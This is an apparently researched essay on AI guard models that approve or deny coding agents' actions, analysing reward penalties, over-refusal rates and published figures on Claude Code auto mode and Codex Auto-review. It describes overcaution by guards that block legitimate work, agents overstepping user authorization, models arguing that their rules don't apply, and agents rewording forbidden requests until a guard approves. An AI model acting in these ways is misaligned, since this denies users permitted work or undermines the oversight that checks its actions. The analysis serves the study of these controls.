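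The annotators who label the denials may fear blame too. Suppose 8% of a certain kind of email are violations, and annotators mark 30% of the legitimate ones as violations to be safe. The interpreter will learn that about 36% of these emails are violations. It will then deny them all, even if a wrongful denial loses five points, because 36% is just above the threshold of 6/17 (about 35%). The penalty never applies to the mislabeled emails, because denying them counts as correct and earns a point.

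Increasing the penalty would be a poor way to correct for cautious labels. If the penalty for a wrongful denial were 50 points, the approval threshold would be 51/62, or 82%. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, the interpreter would approve even the 100 emails with a 60% chance of being violations. It would then approve all 78 violations, and total harm would rise from $110,000 at the best threshold to $390,000.

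Independent labels address the problem more directly. In *MedGuardBench*, medical students labeled about a tenth of the cases without seeing the existing labels. They then reviewed the existing labels, and a majority vote that included a senior reviewer settled disagreements. An operator could do the same with a random sample of denials, using reviewers who wouldn't be blamed for leaks. Reviewers should also record which cases the rule doesn't settle, because penalizing either verdict on those cases would teach the interpreter an arbitrary reading.

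### Why rewarding success is different

Rewarding the interpreter whenever the agent finishes its task would require no labels for wrongful denials, but it would also reward the interpreter for allowing violations that let the agent finish. For example, an agent told to send an invoice completes that task even if it sends the invoice to an impostor.

If right verdicts score +1, wrongful approvals −10 and wrongful denials 0, the developer could add either a five-point penalty for wrongful denials or a five-point bonus whenever the agent finishes the task. If every approved action finishes the task, the bonus raises the score for a right approval to +6 and for a wrongful approval to −5. The agent then scores best by approving any action with less than a 50% chance of being forbidden, compared with 35.3% under the penalty.

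When an action is certain to violate the rule, a penalty for wrongful denials and a success bonus can favor opposite decisions. The penalty doesn't apply to denying a forbidden action, so however large it is, approving the action still scores −10 and denying it scores +1. With a 12-point success bonus, approving the action would score +2, so the interpreter would score higher by approving an action it knows the rule forbids.

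A success bonus would also reward the interpreter for finding narrow readings of the rule. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests, the models produced arguments that their rules didn't apply. A penalty for wrongful denials gives the interpreter less incentive to read the rule narrowly, as long as someone else decides what the rule allows.

WaltzRL provides some evidence that rewarding a reviewer for results can affect its judgments. In one test, Zhang and colleagues kept the conversation model fixed and rewarded the feedback model for improving replies. Its labels were less accurate when it could get that reward without labeling the original reply correctly. The improvements included greater safety, so the test differs from rewarding an interpreter for finished tasks. Even so, it may help in both cases to give a reviewer no reward for a good outcome if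 its verdict was wrong.

Training can instead reward the agent for success. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines an agent's reward as task success minus a penalty for each tool call that a policy gate would deny. In practice, one version trains only on successful runs with no such calls. The gate is not rewarded when the agent succeeds. If the gate is too strict, the agent will also learn to avoid legitimate actions, and the operator will see fewer denials even though the gate's decisions have not improved.

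### Asking the user

An interpreter that can ask a person doesn't have to choose between approving and denying a doubtful action. Suppose the person always knows the right answer, so asking earns the point for a right verdict minus a deduction. With the five-point penalty for wrongful denials, the interpreter's best choices for the same 1,000 emails depend on the size of that deduction.

| Fee for asking | Approve when p is below | Deny when p is above | Emails it asks about |
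|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Never | Never | 1,000 |
| 0.1 points | 0.9% | 98.3% | 400 |
| 1 point | 9.1% | 83.3% | 100 |
| 4 points | 35.3% | 35.3% | 0 |

If asking carries no penalty, the interpreter's best strategy is to ask about everything that isn't certain. It would make no wrongful denials as they are usually counted, but the company would have to check every email itself. A developer who rewarded only low error rates could mistake this for an excellent interpreter.

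The right fee depends on how carefully people answer. If each question takes $20 of an employee's time and the employee is always right, asking about all 1,000 emails costs $20,000, slightly less than the $23,000 it costs to ask about 400 and approve the rest. But if an employee faced with 1,000 questions approves half of the violations without noticing, total harm rises to $215,000, nearly twice the cost of letting the interpreter decide alone at the best threshold.

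Some agents already learn with a reward for seeking help. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) gives correct escalation a weight of 0.10, compared with 0.75 for the severity of blocked actions. It rewards escalation only when it is correct; a bonus for every question would encourage needless ones. A similar rule for interpreters would need labels for unnecessary questions as well as for wrongful denials.

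A guard can also send a blocked action back to the agent and explain why it was blocked, as OpenAI's reviewer for Codex and the guard in *OSGuard* (2026) do. This saves the user's time if the agent can fix the problem. The quality of the explanation probably matters. In the WaltzRL study, template advice based on correct labels left 16.6% of harmless prompts refused, compared with 7.6% for advice from the trained feedback model. However, an agent rewarded for finishing may keep rewording a forbidden request until the guard approves it.

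## Evidence from deployed models that approve or deny agents' actions

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents in which a second model, the reviewer, approves or denies some of the agent's actions. Both companies have published figures from their own employees' daily work with these agents. The figures don't include what penalties, if any, shaped the reviewers, so they can show how often a reviewer blocks legitimate actions but not whether unequal blame is the reason.

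### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. Before then, users approved commands and file changes one by one, unless they set up a sandbox (an isolated area where the agent can do little damage) or turned off the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that the mode might sometimes block harmless actions.

Claude Code first allows any action that uses a tool on its safe list, such as those for reading and searching files, or that matches a narrow command the user has approved in advance. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the interpreter, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch.

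The interpreter first makes a fast check, answering yes or no without reasoning, under the instruction to err toward blocking. If it flags the action, the same model checks the same input more carefully, with the final instruction changed to ask it to reason. The action goes ahead if either check clears it.

The rules leave room for interpretation. Under Anthropic's standard instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who writes "clean up my branches" hasn't authorized the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

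Anthropic tested the interpreter on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what a user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Legitimate actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful check cleared about 95% of the legitimate actions that the fast check had flagged. It also cleared some dangerous ones, so misses rose. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the interpreter identified the danger but judged the user's consent too permissively, accepting weak evidence for it.

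The 17% comes from nine misses in only 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. The 6.6% may be an average over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the careful check can only release actions that the fast check flagged.

The 0.4% false-positive rate is uncertain for other reasons. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which of the 10,000 actions were legitimate. If it counted them all as legitimate, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct. If the 10,000 included file searches and other actions that never reach the interpreter, the rate among actions that do reach it would be higher.

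Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. For every 1,000 actions, the careful check then prevents about 81 wrongful denials and adds about 0.1 wrongful approvals. The check is worth having unless a wrongful approval is more than about 780 times as harmful as a wrongful denial. The harm from deleting a production database could exceed that ratio, but the harm from deleting the wrong branch often wouldn't.

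The careful check in the table drops the instruction to err toward blocking and also adds reasoning, so either change could account for the fall in wrongful denials.

### From one action to a whole session

Even a 0.4% rate of wrongful denials adds up over a long coding session, which can involve hundreds of actions. If the interpreter reviews 200 legitimate actions in a session and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful denial is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. With the fast check alone, the same session would have 17 wrongful denials on average.

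Real errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, an interpreter that doesn't recognize a company's package server may block every download from it. Wrongful denials would then cluster in a few sessions, leaving more sessions with none than the calculation implies.

Auto mode stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions, and these errors were independent, the chance of it blocking any given three legitimate actions in a row would be about one in 16 million. A session that reaches either limit therefore probably contains one repeated misunderstanding, or an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden.

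As with safety classifiers, most blocks can be wrongful when dangerous cases are rare. If one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would, at its published error rates, make 830 correct blocks and 3,996 wrongful ones per million actions, so about 83% of its blocks would be wrongful. If one in 100 were dangerous, that share would fall to about a third at the same error rates.

In the first case, the interpreter wrongly blocked about five actions for every one it blocked correctly. A user who looked only at the blocks would conclude that it was far too strict, but blocking at this rate is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than five times as much harm as a needless denial. This condition is easy to meet if the agent can recover from a denial by itself.

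### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers became less careful as they went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

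The gap is too large to be chance, though people may be more careless in a test environment than with their own code. But the comparison measures only wrongful approvals. Every command in it was dangerous, so an interpreter that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's announcement gives no matching false-positive rate. The March figure is no substitute, because the company had since changed the interpreter. It had added rules that no user request can override, which would tend to increase denials, and more information about where data was going, which could reduce both kinds of error. The testers had answered ordinary prompts in the same sessions, so Anthropic could have run the interpreter on those too and published both rates.

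The same announcement cites a customer's experience as evidence that auto mode does not interfere with legitimate work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the analysis behind this claim, by the payroll and benefits company Gusto. About 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May had included a denial. Vorwerck presents this as a sign that the interpreter is useful without slowing people down.

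The 10% can't support that reading by itself, because it counts correct and wrongful denials together. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 legitimate actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful denial. If Gusto's sessions averaged about that many checked actions, errors alone could produce the 10%. If they averaged many more, the false-positive rate must have been below 0.4% or the errors must have clustered in fewer sessions.

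Some better evidence comes from an engineer at Gusto, who says the denials he has seen made sense and came with an explanation. An independent review of a random sample of denials would settle whether they generally make sense.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its Codex coding agent in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in approved folders and run local commands. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as download a file from the internet, a separate agent reviews the request in place of the user.

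Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how often it denies legitimate requests or approves dangerous ones. If 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer that denies only those 10 has the same 99% approval rate as one that approves them all and denies 10 legitimate requests.

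OpenAI's figure is more informative because the company measured it on requests that users had already approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them, so if every user was right, it wrongly denied 0.9%. But people often approve prompts without reading them closely, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, so some of those denials may have been correct.

Trębacz and colleagues also give an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, including those that never left the sandbox, so the reviewer denied 0.07%. We can't tell which reviewer is stricter by comparing either this figure or the 0.9% with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the companies used different denominators and different ways to decide what was legitimate.

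OpenAI used synthetic cases to test for the other error, approving actions that should be denied. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Together with the 0.9%, this suggests that the reviewer doesn't simply approve everything.

OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution on its own after more than half of denials. Many denials therefore don't end the task, but they could still be needless. An agent might, for example, work around a needless denial by writing code that it could have downloaded.

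### Permission that a guard doesn't recognize

A user can authorize an action without supplying every detail. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent has to look up Alice's account number, but the user still chose who to pay.

Some guards look for hidden malicious instructions by measuring how much an action depends on outside text. Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases to test whether this method makes legitimate lookups look suspicious. Each case kept the authorized action the same and changed only the source of one detail, from the user's message to a legitimate tool. In all 24 cases, the action got a more attack-like score when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorized one.

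A more lenient threshold didn't solve the problem. Thresholds lenient enough to allow every authorized action also allowed 75% of the unauthorized actions when one model calculated the score and 62.5% when another did. A different blame ratio can't fix this, because the guard was measuring the wrong thing.

Two complete guards also had trouble telling authorized actions from unauthorized ones. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AgentWatcher distinguished the two fairly well when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but flagged every action when the text conflicted with the request. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%.

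These rates come from research systems under deliberately difficult conditions, so they don't apply to commercial products, but the underlying problem can still occur there. If a user tells an agent to send last month's invoices to "our accountant", the agent may look up the address in the company's contact list. Auto mode's interpreter doesn't receive lookup results, so it can't distinguish an address the agent found from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation because lookup results could contain hidden instructions.

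Ordinary code can make the same kind of mistake. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes that companies deposit money to back specific promises about their agents. If a program finds a broken promise in an agent's records, the affected user gets a payout. The program raised false alarms in 20 of 298 runs without a violation (6.7%), and in 22 (7.4%) after the researchers added more detail to the records.

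In 15 of the 22 false alarms, the user had given permission only in an ordinary message, which the program couldn't interpret. One user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the address wasn't on the program's list of approved recipients. A language model that read the message should avoid most of these errors.

The other seven involved ambiguous rules, which the program often read too literally. One rule told the agent to read documents before sharing them outside the company. A user asked the agent to share a named file with an outside colleague, and the agent did so without opening it. Another rule capped identical requests at three. It was meant to stop agents from getting stuck in loops, but the program also counted the times an agent reread a document while editing it.

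Not all of these were clearly false alarms. Hua and colleagues took their labels from a majority vote of three language models. In a sample of 30 runs from the test set that produced the two rules above, people found five violations and the models caught only one. The people counted the repeated rereading as a violation.

Nobody had penalized the program for missing violations, so its strictness in these cases came from missing information and literal reading, not from blame.

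### When several checks must agree

Companies may put several guards in front of the same action. In *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), each guard's verdict is to allow the action, give the agent feedback, ask the user to confirm, or block the action. When the verdicts differ, the strictest one applies. This makes the outcome predictable and avoids using another model to settle disagreements.

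The rule also accumulates the guards' wrongful denials. If five independent guards each wrongly block 2% of legitimate actions, together they block 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). An agent that needs 20 such actions would then have an 87% chance of at least one wrongful denial. If all five guards made the same mistakes, the combined rate would stay at 2%, so the figure depends on how much their errors overlap.

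Auto mode combines its two checks in the opposite way. It blocks an action only if both flag it, which reduces wrongful denials and increases wrongful approvals.

An agent can remain useful under the strictest-verdict rule. MAS-Guard reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3% across three agent models, and all three agents still completed enough harmless work to meet the researchers' standard, which several competing guards failed. The standard allowed a small loss, since an agent only had to reach the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its performance without guards. Kachuee and colleagues run only the guards relevant to each event and respond to some violations with feedback instead of a block, which should limit how much the restrictions accumulate.

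*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on the same operations with and without valid permission. Adding a second reviewer removed some errors, but the pair also blocked operations that had valid permission. Many of the blocks came from reviews that failed to produce a usable answer.

Such failures can also be hard to see in a commercial product. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, when auto mode's interpreter returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action but leaves it out of the user's list of recent denials. An operator who used that list to count wrongful denials would miss these.

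*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a reasoning model that reviews actions flagged by a simpler system. The model cleared 23 of 73 flagged legitimate actions (32%), while Anthropic's careful check cleared 95%. The model had no access to the results of the agent's lookups and tended to keep a flag in uncertain cases.

Auto mode's careful check lacks those results too, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic deliberately tuned its fast check to flag too much, and many of those flags may have been easy to dismiss.

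### Retries, appeals and settings

Anthropic says that when auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent has to retry once and usually finds another way, but Anthropic gives no success rate. If nobody is present to answer, Claude Code ends the run when it reaches the limit on denials.

In other tasks, the agent has no alternative to the blocked action. In *TACT-Bench*'s customer service tests, a guard that checked store policy blocked at least one action in 24.7% of 1,242 harmless episodes. *TACT-Bench* classifies 322 of the 374 blocked actions as authorized. The guard later allowed 175 of these, for example after the customer confirmed the request, but never approved the other 147. These occurred in 101 episodes, and the agent failed in 100 of those episodes.

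Ahad and colleagues observed something similar when they ran agents with AttriGuard to the end of their tasks. The user got the authorized result in none of the nine runs where the guard blocked an authorized action while outside text conflicted with the user's request. When the guard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 runs. An agent can therefore return to the user's task after a correct denial, but a wrongful denial may leave it no way to complete that task.

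Users can also appeal denials. In Claude Code, they can select a recent denial from a list and mark it for retry. In OpenAI's Codex, they can approve one exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

Users can often get an action approved by being more specific. Under auto mode's rules, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work, but "force-push this branch" does. Some rules apply whatever the user wants. By default, the interpreter should never approve an action that would send a company's secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

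Repeated denials usually mean that the settings need to change. Anthropic's guide lists blocked pushes to a company's own repositories as one of the most common false positives. They happen because the interpreter initially treats only the current project as trusted. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft the list of trusted places for the user.

If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI similarly recommends extending the sandbox to cover them before making the reviewer more lenient. It also monitors which denials users override. This partly makes up for one-sided feedback.

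Some users make their interpreter stricter. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, including emails. His interpreter wouldn't approve sending the invoice even if there were no doubt that the address belonged to the accountant. That denial would be correct under his rule, and he would bear most of the inconvenience.

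### Users who switch the checks off

Many users turn off or weaken permission checks, and so lose the protection they provide. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues report similar behavior at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which is nearly as permissive as having no check.

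These figures describe reactions to constant prompts, not to wrongful denials by a model. But a model that blocked too much could have the same effect, and being stricter could then make users less safe.

Auto mode's fast check alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions, while both checks together missed 17%. If Anthropic used only the fast check, and more than about 11% of users turned off all protection because of the extra denials, more of these actions would get through than with both checks. This assumes that those users are otherwise typical and that none would have turned off protection under the more lenient two-check system. The 11% is also very approximate because the sample was small.

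The harm from a wrongful denial should therefore include the chance that it leads a user to switch to a riskier setting. Leaving this out overstates both the harm ratio and how strict the best threshold is.

### Commercial pressure to approve

A company that sells a coding agent has a commercial reason to avoid wrongful denials, because customers notice an interrupted task at once and can switch to a competitor. OpenAI advertises that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Anthropic advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default, and that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more proposed code changes. Early adopters may already have been more productive, so the 25% isn't a reliable estimate of auto mode's effect.

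Auto mode's design is the clearest evidence that this pressure matters. Anthropic's first check blocked too much legitimate work, so the company added a second check, even though doing so let more dangerous actions through. A company concerned only with blame for harmful approvals would have had no reason to add it.

The pressure is weaker when the person who suffers from a denial doesn't choose the product. An administrator can impose rules on a whole company that individual engineers can't remove, and a shopper whose refund is blocked has no access to the store's settings. Fear of a grave harm can also outweigh customers' complaints, as it did when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters it considered too strict.

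Commercial pressure can also push an interpreter too far toward approval. Leaks draw fewer complaints when nobody notices them or when the people whose data leaked aren't customers.

Over-restriction matters more as automatic review becomes the norm. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many people now rely on the reviewing model without having chosen it, and they may be less likely than early adopters to adjust its settings or report its mistakes.
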